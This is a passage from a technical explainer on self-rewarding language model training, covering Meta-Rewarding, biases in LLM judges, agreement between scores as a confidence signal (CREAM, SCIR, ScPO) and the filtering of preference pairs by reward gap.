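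They also tried leaving out the seed gradings. The model's scores then converged on 4, and so many prompts ended in ties that the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs. The policies still improved, but much less. The self-grades were useful only when DPO could also learn from the low-scoring answers. In another experiment, they used the grades only to select good examples, adding 11,254 answers with a perfect 5 to ordinary fine-tuning. The resulting model had 29% wins and 30% losses against the model trained without them.

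### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues trained the policy only to write better answers, so any improvement in its judging was a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train both skills. The same model writes answers, judges them, and acts as a meta-judge that compares two of its own judgements.

Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on the seed gradings from the earlier paper. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times, for about 385,000 gradings per round. Each answer's score was the average of its 11 grades.

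They used these scores to choose answer pairs with a rule that also controls length. A parameter ρ sets how close an answer's score must be to the best or worst score to count as roughly equal to it. Suppose the scores for one prompt range from 2.5 to 4.5 and ρ is 0.4. Every answer with at least 3.7 counts as good, and the shortest of these becomes the chosen answer. Every answer with at most 3.3 counts as poor, and the longest of these becomes the rejected one. If ρ is 0, the rule picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

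For each prompt, the judge's training data came from the answer whose 11 grades varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and decided which had applied the rubric more accurately. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these verdicts gave each judgement a score, and the highest- and lowest-scoring judgements formed a preference pair. DPO used both judgement pairs and answer pairs in the first two rounds, and only answer pairs in the last two.

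The baseline in the table is self-rewarding with the length rule but no judge training. The agreement figures count a tie as half right.

| Measure | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| | Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
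| Agreement with human rankings | Self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| | Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Both methods improved the policy a lot, with little change in answer length. Meta-Rewarding finished four points ahead, but a difference in ρ may explain part of the lead. Meta-Rewarding used ρ between 0.32 and 0.4 from the second round onwards, while the baseline used 0 until the fourth round and then 0.1. Raising the baseline's ρ to 0.3 in the fourth round brought it only to 35.8%, though that does not show what a higher ρ in earlier rounds would have done. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding scored 29.1% and the baseline 27.3%, each with an uncertainty of about two points.

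The Meta-Rewarding judge's agreement with human rankings peaked after the second round and then fell back to its starting level. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's own answers had drifted from the human-written answers in the test. They also had each judge pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama 3 model, and asked GPT-4 to compare the two. After the second round, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge 72% of the time and with the baseline judge 60% of the time. After the fourth round the figures were 79% and 78%, so the baseline had caught up without any judge training.

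The meta-judge also deteriorated. It preferred the judgement with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also chose whichever judgement came first in 68% of comparisons, up from 44%. Training on these verdicts raised the judge's average grade from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With so many grades near the maximum, the judge became less able to separate good answers from better ones, which is one reason repeated self-rewarding can stall.

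Self-judging has helped less with mathematics. Meta-Rewarding improved results on math questions only slightly, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer.

### What a single grade loses

A judge's written grade is a single token picked from its probabilities, often the most likely one. Suppose the judge's probabilities for grades of 3, 4 and 5 are 5%, 60% and 35% for the starch answer, and 30%, 60% and 10% for the drying answer. The most likely grade is 4 for both, so the pair ties and drops out of training. Weighting the grades by probability gives averages of 4.3 and 3.8, which puts the starch answer clearly ahead.

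Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two ways of reading a grade, using four judges and two sets of answer pairs with human labels. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges graded without writing out their reasons, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, the collection of verified pairs by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o.

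Ties explain most of the difference. On a nine-point scale, the most likely grade was the same for both answers in 35% of Llama's pairs and 17% of GPT-4o's. The weighted average still picked the better answer in about 70% of these ties. A finer scale did not reliably reduce ties, because models favour a few familiar numbers. With 99 points, Llama's tie rate fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the probabilities usually beats taking a single grade, and that the best range of grades varies with the judge and the dataset.

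Asking a judge for reasons before a grade can make its grade probabilities less useful. Once a model has written "this answer is thorough but slightly vague", the grade is nearly determined. When Llama wrote its reasons first, the spread of its grade probabilities shrank by about 40%, and the accuracy of the weighted average fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. This matters for self-rewarding because both Yuan's and Wu's judges write a justification. To address this, both methods sample several justifications and average the resulting grades, which preserves some of the variation between lines of reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test that approach.

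Coarse grades also cause conflicts between a judge's grades and its pairwise comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 70B grade answers on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. The two methods disagreed on 23.3% of pairs. Asking for a grade out of 100 and taking the weighted average cut this to 14.9%. Part of that drop is almost automatic, because equal grades count as a conflict whenever the pairwise comparison has a winner, and two answers rarely have exactly the same average.

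### From a grade to a probability

Weights, offsets and soft labels need a probability that the chosen answer is better, and a difference of one point between two grades does not supply one. A yes-or-no verdict comes closer. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual formula for a judge that decides whether an answer is correct:

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{Q_{\text{yes}}}{Q_{\text{yes}} + Q_{\text{no}}}$$

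Here Q_yes is the total probability of all the tokens that mean yes, such as "Yes" and "YES", at the point where the verdict appears. Q_no is the same total for no. If Q_yes is 0.6 and Q_no is 0.2, p(yes) is 0.75. When the model compares two answers, the tokens are the names of the answers. The PaLM experiment with soft preference labels obtained its probabilities this way.

Repeated grades can also give a probability that one answer is better than another. If the judge grades each of two answers 11 times, there are 121 pairs of grades to compare. Suppose the first answer's grade is higher in 70 pairs, lower in 30 and equal in 21. Counting each tie as half, the first answer's probability of being better is 80.5/121, or 67%. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a version of this calculation that used the grade probabilities instead of samples. On RewardBench, its mean squared error was 0.096 for GPT-4o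 and 0.161 for Llama. Using only the most likely grade gave errors of 0.118 and 0.192, and answering 50% every time would give 0.25.

Still, this kind of probability measures how consistently the judge prefers an answer. A judge that always gives the drying explanation a higher grade would assign it a probability of 100%, however many grades it wrote. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured only judging accuracy and did not train any policies on the finer scores.

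### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on the order in which it reads two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this on 1,120 pairs by running each comparison in both orders. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 44.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when swapping the answers changes the winner, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. If the winner changed in all of Llama's inconsistent pairs, its accuracy with a randomly chosen order would be at most 62%, even if it judged every other pair correctly.

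The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, order affected the same model's verdict in 329 comparisons, and 83% of those favoured the second summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured the second summary in 87% of 908 such comparisons. A fixed correction, such as subtracting a set amount from the first answer's score, could therefore worsen the bias on a new task.

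The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. Many researchers call the result a tie if the two verdicts conflict, but this discards how confident the judge was in each. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, yet the average is 0.65 in favour of A. When Llama 3.1 8B could choose either answer or a tie, averaging the probabilities before picking a verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. TrustJudge also adds up the probabilities from the two orders. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the effect of order within a Bradley-Terry model, then adjusts the result using a limited number of human comparisons.

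Grading each answer separately, as Yuan and Wu do, avoids the problem of answer order. It may also suit small policies better. When it gave no written reasons, Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate on RewardBench grading answers separately (79.3%) than picking the better of two (68.6%), though GPT-4o did better with direct comparisons. Separate grades can still depend on the order of items in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced mix of orders and found that the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases, even with the least biased judge. Shuffling the rubric items between repeated gradings is a simple precaution.

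### Length bias

A judge has length bias if it gives a higher grade to the longer of two equally good answers. This is especially dangerous in self-rewarding because the next policy learns to write longer answers, which the same judge then grades.

Wu and colleagues tested their length rule in the fourth round of the self-rewarding baseline:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Average answer, characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
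|---|---|---|---|
| Grades only (ρ = 0) | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Drop pairs with a chosen answer over 2,500 characters | 1,982 | 33.3% | 32.9% |

A higher ρ made answers shorter and lowered the raw win rate by four points, while the length-controlled rate rose by about one point. Dropping pairs with long chosen answers lowered both rates. These figures show how length bias affects training, but not how many points the judge adds for extra text.

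The judge was not obviously more biased towards length than a separate reward model. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a large external reward model, to choose the first round's pairs, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, against 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. They suspect that the external model's length bias caused the lower rate. The meta-judge also preferred longer judgements, so they dropped judgement pairs in which the chosen judgement exceeded about 1,000 characters.

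### Self-preference and mistakes about one's own answers

Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good answers from other models. It is easy to confuse with accurate judgement, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. A weak judge can also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer and how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from another model.

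In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues removed the influence of writing style by having models score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. When the selections were labelled, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, which suggests that judges can also be biased without labels when they read full answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats a judge's preference for models from its own family as a separate effect.

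In self-rewarding, however, both answers in a pair come from the policy. Suppose the judge's grade for an answer is its true quality q, plus a bonus b for being the judge's own, plus an error e that depends on the particular answer. The reward gap between two of its own answers is

$$(q_1 + b + e_1) - (q_2 + b + e_2) = (q_1 - q_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

When a model grades two of its own answers, any bonus it gives equally to all its own writing cancels. If it grades the drying explanation above the starch explanation, the cause is the difference between its grading errors on the two, which can reverse the preference label. A general bias towards its own writing matters when training pairs mix the policy's answers with those of other models, or when a related model judges the final result.

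The cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the same for every answer. *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. If the judge scores low-perplexity text higher, its more typical answers would get a larger bonus, which would affect pairs of its own answers too. A large bonus could also push many grades up to 5 and create ties.

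Tests on human-written answers, such as the one in which Yuan and colleagues report 81.7% agreement, do not measure how well a model ranks its own answers. Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring this with the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and they kept the 170 pairs for which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. Llama's averaged grades agreed with GPT-4 on 56% of these pairs, counting ties as half. That is only slightly better than guessing, and with so few pairs the uncertainty is about four points.

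The same model did somewhat better when it picked the best and worst of seven answers, with 61% agreement once ties were excluded. After fine-tuning on the seed gradings, agreement rose to 74% on this task but did not improve on the 170 pairs. Large differences in grade therefore seem more reliable than small ones, which may be why taking the best and worst of several answers works even when the judge can barely rank two random answers. All the later judges in this test graded answers from the original Llama 3 model, so the figures do not measure how well a trained policy ranks the answers it writes after several rounds.

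## Agreement between scores as a measure of confidence

A judge can give two answers very different grades and still put them in the wrong order, so a large reward gap does not guarantee that the label is right. Several methods instead score the same answers in two ways and treat the label as less reliable when the scores disagree. To stay self-rewarding, they must get both scores from the policy. CREAM compares the rankings of successive versions of the policy. Self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) compares the model's written verdict with its implicit reward. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) counts how many sampled solutions reach the same final answer.

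The case for all of them rests on a short calculation. Suppose one score picks the better answer with probability a and the other with probability b, and that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. When they pick the same answer, the probability that it is the better one is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two scores make independent errors and each is right on 70% of pairs, they agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 84% of those. If one of them is right only half the time, its agreement doesn't make the other more likely to be right.

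### Successive versions of the policy

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) designed CREAM for models of about 7 billion parameters, which they found too weak to write out grades for answers. The policy writes five answers to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward, measured against the original model. The previous round's policy then ranks the same five answers. CREAM compares the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on eight of them, τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

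Averaging over all prompts and rescaling to run from 0 to 1 gives the consistency rate C, which sets the mix of ordinary and reversed DPO loss:

$$C = \text{average of } \frac{\tau + 1}{2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l are the current policy's best and worst of the five. The mixture is equivalent to a soft label of C, so when C = 0.8, training moves each margin towards log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

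Because C is an average, every pair in a round gets the same soft label. When the rankings have been unstable overall, CREAM therefore makes training more cautious about every pair, not just the doubtful ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five sets of science, common-sense and arithmetic questions. The prompts included the training questions from these sets, without their answers. Before preference training, average accuracy was 80.24% for Llama 3 and 49.35% for Llama 2. The table shows average accuracy after each of two rounds.

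| Labels | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, hard labels | 80.99% | 80.71% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Implicit reward, soft label set by hand | 80.89% | 81.29% | 48.22% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Outside reward model plus known answers | 83.09% | 82.12% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

On Llama 3, CREAM gained three points over the starting model and scored higher than training on labels from an outside reward model. On Llama 2, it gained only about one point while training on the outside labels gained ten, so its main benefit there was preventing the collapse that hard labels caused. By the end of a longer, five-round run on Llama 3, CREAM had slipped from a peak of 83.65% to 82.73%, while training on hard labels had fallen to 68.59%.

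The ablations support cautious labels more clearly than using agreement to set them. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by a constant weight of 0.25 gave 81.32% accuracy after two rounds on Llama 3, two points below CREAM, perhaps because a weight does not limit the margins. But when Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own value of C, which is closer to the idea of trusting disputed labels less, accuracy fell from 83.37% to 82.24%. They attribute the drop to noise, which is plausible because each value is based on only ten pairs of answers.

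CREAM's lead over the hand-set soft label is harder to explain. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, and report that CREAM's C averaged 0.39 in the first round and 0.92 in the second. If they had searched separately in each round, they would have tried a value within 0.1 of CREAM's each time. So either they kept one value for both rounds, or some of the two-point lead is noise.

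The value of 0.39 is also odd in itself, because a soft label below 0.5 favours the rejected answer. If training used this value, it pushed margins towards −0.45. Wang and colleagues call the value acceptable, even though their derivation of the soft label from a penalty on overconfidence gives only values between 0.5 and 1.

The low value probably has little to do with the quality of the labels. In the first round, the previous policy is the original model, whose implicit reward against itself is zero for every answer, so CREAM ranks answers by the original model's log-probability instead. The current policy's score is its own log-probability minus the original model's. An answer with a high probability under the original model therefore tends to be high in the previous policy's ranking and low in the current policy's.

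### Written verdicts and the implicit reward

A policy trained with DPO on its own grades can rank a pair of responses either by writing a verdict or by using its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B on its own written grades for three rounds and compared the two rankings after each round. The two rankings disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs the model had just trained on and on 50% to 52% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

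The model's poor judging is enough to explain this disagreement. On RewardBench, its written grades ranked only about 50% of pairs correctly, and a score that is no more accurate than chance will disagree with any independent score half the time.

SCIR trains the two scores to agree. Let P be the probability that the implicit reward gives to one of the answers being better, computed against the base Mistral model. Let Q be the probability that the model names that answer when asked to compare the pair, averaged over two judging prompts and both orders of the answers. The consistency loss is

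$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = \mathbb{1}[P \text{ confident}]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q \text{ confident}]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P)\big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and a score counts as confident when it gives either answer a probability above 0.7. A bar marks a value that training treats as fixed. If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.6, only the left half applies, and it moves Q towards 0.8 without changing P. H is the entropy, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. Without the entropy term, the two scores could agree perfectly by both staying at 0.5.

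SCIR adds this to the ordinary DPO loss, which it applies only to pairs where the two scores currently agree on the better answer. It recomputes both scores at every training step, so a pair can enter or leave the DPO loss as the model changes.

Each round used 4,000 prompts, with one pair of answers per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The outside reward model is Skywork-Reward-8B.

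| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written grades | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| Outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |

SCIR also raised the instruction-tuned version of Mistral from 22.06% to 35.02%, while the written-grade baseline reached only 24.01%. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same with either method. Agreement may not account for all of SCIR's gains, because its judge compares answers directly under four prompt variants and corrects for length, while the baseline scores each answer separately.

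To measure what each part contributed, Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round from the same second-round model, leaving out one part at a time. The win rate fell from 24.92% to 22.69% without the consistency loss and to 22.43% without DPO on the agreed pairs. Removing the extra judging prompts, the length correction or an adjustment to the reference model lowered the win rate by between 1.1 and 1.5 points. All of these versions still beat the second round's 18.49% by at least 3.9 points.

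The version without DPO could still improve because the consistency loss is a form of preference training. P depends on the policy's margin, so moving P towards a confident verdict trains the policy to favour the answer the judge chose. No ablation applied DPO to every pair regardless of agreement, so the benefit of discarding disputed pairs remains unmeasured.

### Votes among sampled answers

Agreement can be much stronger evidence of correctness when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two scores that both mislabel a pair always agree, because there is only one wrong label, whereas two wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem can end in different numbers. Suppose two solutions are each right half the time, independently, and two wrong ones match one time in ten. Two matching solutions are then right with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.025), or 91%. Two binary labels that are each right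 half the time are still right only half the time when they agree.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, built preference pairs on this principle. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, and each final answer gets one vote for every solution that reaches it. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. In the first round, ScPO drops the problem unless the most common answer has at least half the votes. The loss is

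$$-w \log \sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{w}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

where V counts votes, k is the number of solutions and |y_w| is the length of the chosen one. If five of eight solutions end in 42, two in 40 and one in 36, the weight w is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The second term directly raises the probability of the chosen solution, which plain DPO doesn't guarantee.

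The next table shows the accuracy of single answers from Llama 3 8B after two rounds.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17% | 14.46% |
| Pairs labelled by an outside reward model | 50.11% | 18.08% |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers, no rejected answers | 56.71% | 16.96% |
| ScPO without the weight | 62.62% | 18.74% |
| ScPO | 63.91% | 19.72% |
| Pairs labelled with the known answers | 64.29% | 20.32% |

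On both benchmarks, models trained on votes scored within a point of models trained on the known answers. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, ScPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter version's 17.2%. The method applies only where a program can extract a final answer and compare it with others, so it does not help with open-ended requests.

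The weight contributed much less than the votes themselves. It added 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH in the first round, and 1.3 and 1.0 after the second. When the trained models instead took a majority vote over eight answers at test time, the weight helped in three of the four comparisons but lowered accuracy on MATH from 25.58% to 24.58% after two rounds. (The paper's text says that the weighted loss won every time.)

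The filter had already removed the problems with the fewest votes, so fewer low-confidence problems remained to be down-weighted. Weights below 1 also shrink the average update. Prasad and colleagues did not test a constant weight of the same average size, so some of the gain may come from smaller updates.

### When scores share an error

If the policy has wrongly learned that bread goes stale by drying out, its votes, verdicts and implicit rewards may all favour that explanation, and so may the previous round's model. Their agreement would then increase confidence in the wrong label.

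Suppose 20 out of 100 pairs involve misconceptions that make both scores wrong. On the other 80, each score is right 87.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each score is therefore right on 70 of the 100 pairs, as in the opening example.

| | Independent errors | Shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each score | 70% | 70% |
| Pairs on which they agree | 58% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 84% | 74% |

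The scores now agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. If a filter discards the disputed pairs, pairs affected by the misconceptions make up 24% of the remaining data instead of 20%. Adding a third score with the same misconceptions makes the filtered data slightly worse, because it removes some correctly labelled pairs but none of the shared mistakes. All three scores agree on about 74 pairs and are right on 73% of those.

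For agreement to count as independent evidence, one score's mistake on a pair must not make the other's more likely. Scores from related models rarely meet this condition. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on 1,133 RewardBench pairs and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

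$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.206, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. CREAM compares a policy with the version it was trained from, and these are probably even more closely related than the two Qwen judges.

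Repeated samples from one model can add little information because they share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The random variation between samples was independent, but samples for the same question shared an error specific to that question. Thirty estimates from a typical model carried about as much information as 1.08 independent ones. Mixing different models raised this only to 1.65.

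Wrong answers also match far more often than the one time in ten assumed earlier. On the HELM benchmarks, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, if two models are each right half the time, an answer they agree on would be right only 63% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer to four of 198 science questions because of a shared convention or assumption. On one chemistry question, for example, they all followed the convention of reporting enthalpy per mole.

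A more independent second score may help, though the evidence is limited. When Wang and colleagues replaced the previous policy's ranking with one from the outside scorer, first-round accuracy rose from 48.8% to 50.2% on Llama 2 but hardly changed on Llama 3. SCIR makes the two scores less independent by training them towards each other. The more this training causes them to agree, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that the label is correct.

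### Does agreement predict accuracy?

Prasad and colleagues tested this by checking their MATH pairs against the known answers. They measured how much more often the chosen answer was correct than the rejected one.

| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Accuracy gap, chosen minus rejected | MATH accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.44% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.34% |
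| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.36% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.76% |

Labels with more votes were better, although the strictest filter left too few pairs to train on. Across the test questions, the rank correlation between votes and correctness (Somers' D, where 1 is perfect) was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. The correlation was also higher with more samples: on GSM8K, it was 0.39 with two and 0.89 with sixteen. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found a similar pattern with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on mathematics problems, where the majority answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly as its votes fell.

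Agreement can be a poor guide to correctness on questions that are too hard for the model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on difficult science problems and found that agreement among a few samples did not show which problems would benefit from voting over more samples. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek answered nine audited trivia questions wrongly, and on four of them all three additional samples supported the error. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet's eight errors.

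Reasoning models may need separate tests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. In some cases, a high log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with it on. The vote shares that worked for Llama 3 8B may therefore be too low for newer models.

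Preference training has a similar effect because it makes a model's samples more alike. The most common answer's share of the vote rose after every round of ScPO. Prasad and colleagues think the rise came partly from greater accuracy, but also from a loss of diversity and a training objective that rewards common answers. For the second round, they raised the minimum vote share to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH.

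Zhou and colleagues found that when the verdict and the implicit reward agreed on a RewardBench pair, their shared label was more likely to be correct than a label from either score alone. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, the accuracy of these agreed labels fell over successive rounds of ordinary self-rewarding but rose with SCIR, so agreement was still useful after the scores had been trained to agree. However, SCIR has to label the policy's own answers, and RewardBench is not made up of those.

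In CREAM, successive policies eventually ordered 92% of answer pairs the same way, but their accuracy on labelled pairs was no higher than 70%. A soft label of 0.92 sets a target margin of 2.44, whereas 70% accuracy would justify a margin of only 0.85. A policy that barely changes in a round will agree almost perfectly with the previous one, whether or not their rankings are correct.

The remaining errors do more damage if they all push the policy in the same direction. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied reinforcement learning with majority votes as the reward and found that a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. The rest came from other prompts in the batch. The effects of wrong votes on unrelated questions largely cancelled out, so the average update closely matched one based on the correct answers, although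 training on correct answers still gave better final results.

If DPO behaves similarly, an isolated misconception about bread would do little harm, but a bias that affects most pairs would not cancel out. For example, judges and implicit rewards both tend to favour longer answers, so agreement between them cannot remove that bias. Even with a length correction, the average answer from SCIR's Mistral model grew from 953 to 1,941 characters.

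## Whether to keep confident pairs or difficult ones

A filter based on the reward gap can keep either the pairs with large gaps or those with small gaps. A large gap suggests that the label is right, because the score clearly favours one answer. But a policy that already ranks two answers correctly and confidently may have little to learn from them, so it could learn more from pairs with small gaps. Researchers have published methods of both kinds, and each kind has outperformed training on all the data in some experiments.

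### Why label noise decides

Suppose the policy has scored 200 pairs of its own answers. It gives the higher-scoring answer a 95% probability of being better in 100 clear pairs and 55% in 100 close pairs. If these probabilities are accurate, the higher-scoring answer is the worse one in about 5 of the clear pairs and 45 of the close ones.

If the policy labels the pairs itself, it mislabels those 5 clear pairs and 45 close pairs, so the clear pairs are much better training data. If a perfectly reliable person labels them instead, training corrects the policy on those same pairs, and the close pairs provide nine times as many corrections.

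Real labellers fall in between. GPT-4, for example, agreed with experts much less often when two models were close in quality. A labeller who is right on 98% of the clear pairs and 70% of the close ones would get 3 more clear pairs and 15 more close pairs right than the policy. If the labeller's accuracy on the close pairs fell to 55%, paying for those labels would gain nothing.

Many datasets already have labels before scoring. In these datasets, the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so it is negative when the scorer rates the rejected answer higher. The table assumes a scorer that orders 80% of pairs correctly and whose errors are independent of the labelling errors.

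| Share of labels that are wrong | Label is right when the scorer agrees | Label is right when the scorer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 94% | 50% |
| 40% | 86% | 27% |

When the labels are clean, the scorer is wrong every time it disagrees with a label. If the scorer is the policy itself, these pairs are the most useful ones to train it on. When 40% of the labels are wrong, nearly three quarters of the disagreements would train the policy to prefer the worse response.

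### Keeping the large gaps

Self-Reviewing and Alignment (SeRA) keeps the confident pairs. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters for three rounds, starting with ordinary DPO on all of UltraFeedback. Before each later round, SeRA ranks the UltraFeedback pairs by the policy's implicit reward gap and keeps the 70% with the largest gaps, with their original GPT-4 labels. The policy also writes new answers to each prompt, and SeRA pairs the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward. The new pairs with the largest gaps replace the discarded 30%, so the policy's own reward labels only 30% of the training pairs in these rounds.

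The table shows how often Claude 3 preferred each trained model to its instruction-tuned starting point on the Alpaca test questions, counting each tie as half a win. Iterative DPO is the closest comparison, since it also updates the reference model every round.

| Model | DPO | Iterative DPO | SeRA | SeRA with more self-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 55.1% | 64.5% | 74.2% | 70.0% |
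| Pythia 2.8B | 53.0% | 63.2% | 70.7% | 77.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.4% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 92.7% |

With the same amount of data, SeRA clearly beat iterative DPO on the two small models but not on Mistral. The version in the last column trained on 2.7 times as many pairs, so its results do not isolate the effect of selection.

Ko and colleagues tested the filter alone on TinyLlama, using two datasets with human labels. Iterative DPO on every pair scored 63.0 on Anthropic's dialogues and 59.6 on Reddit summaries. Keeping only the pairs with large gaps raised these scores to 65.4 and 61.0, and adding self-labelled pairs raised them further, to 66.1 and 62.7.

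They also swapped 20% or 40% of UltraFeedback's labels at random, and SeRA's lead over DPO and iterative DPO grew, as expected from the arithmetic. But random swaps are probably the easiest errors for this filter to catch, because they follow no pattern the policy could learn. If a labeller consistently preferred longer answers, the policy could learn the same preference, and its implicit reward would then agree with the bad labels. The filter may help even here, because TinyLlama's implicit reward depended less on length after training on the filtered pairs than after training on all of them.

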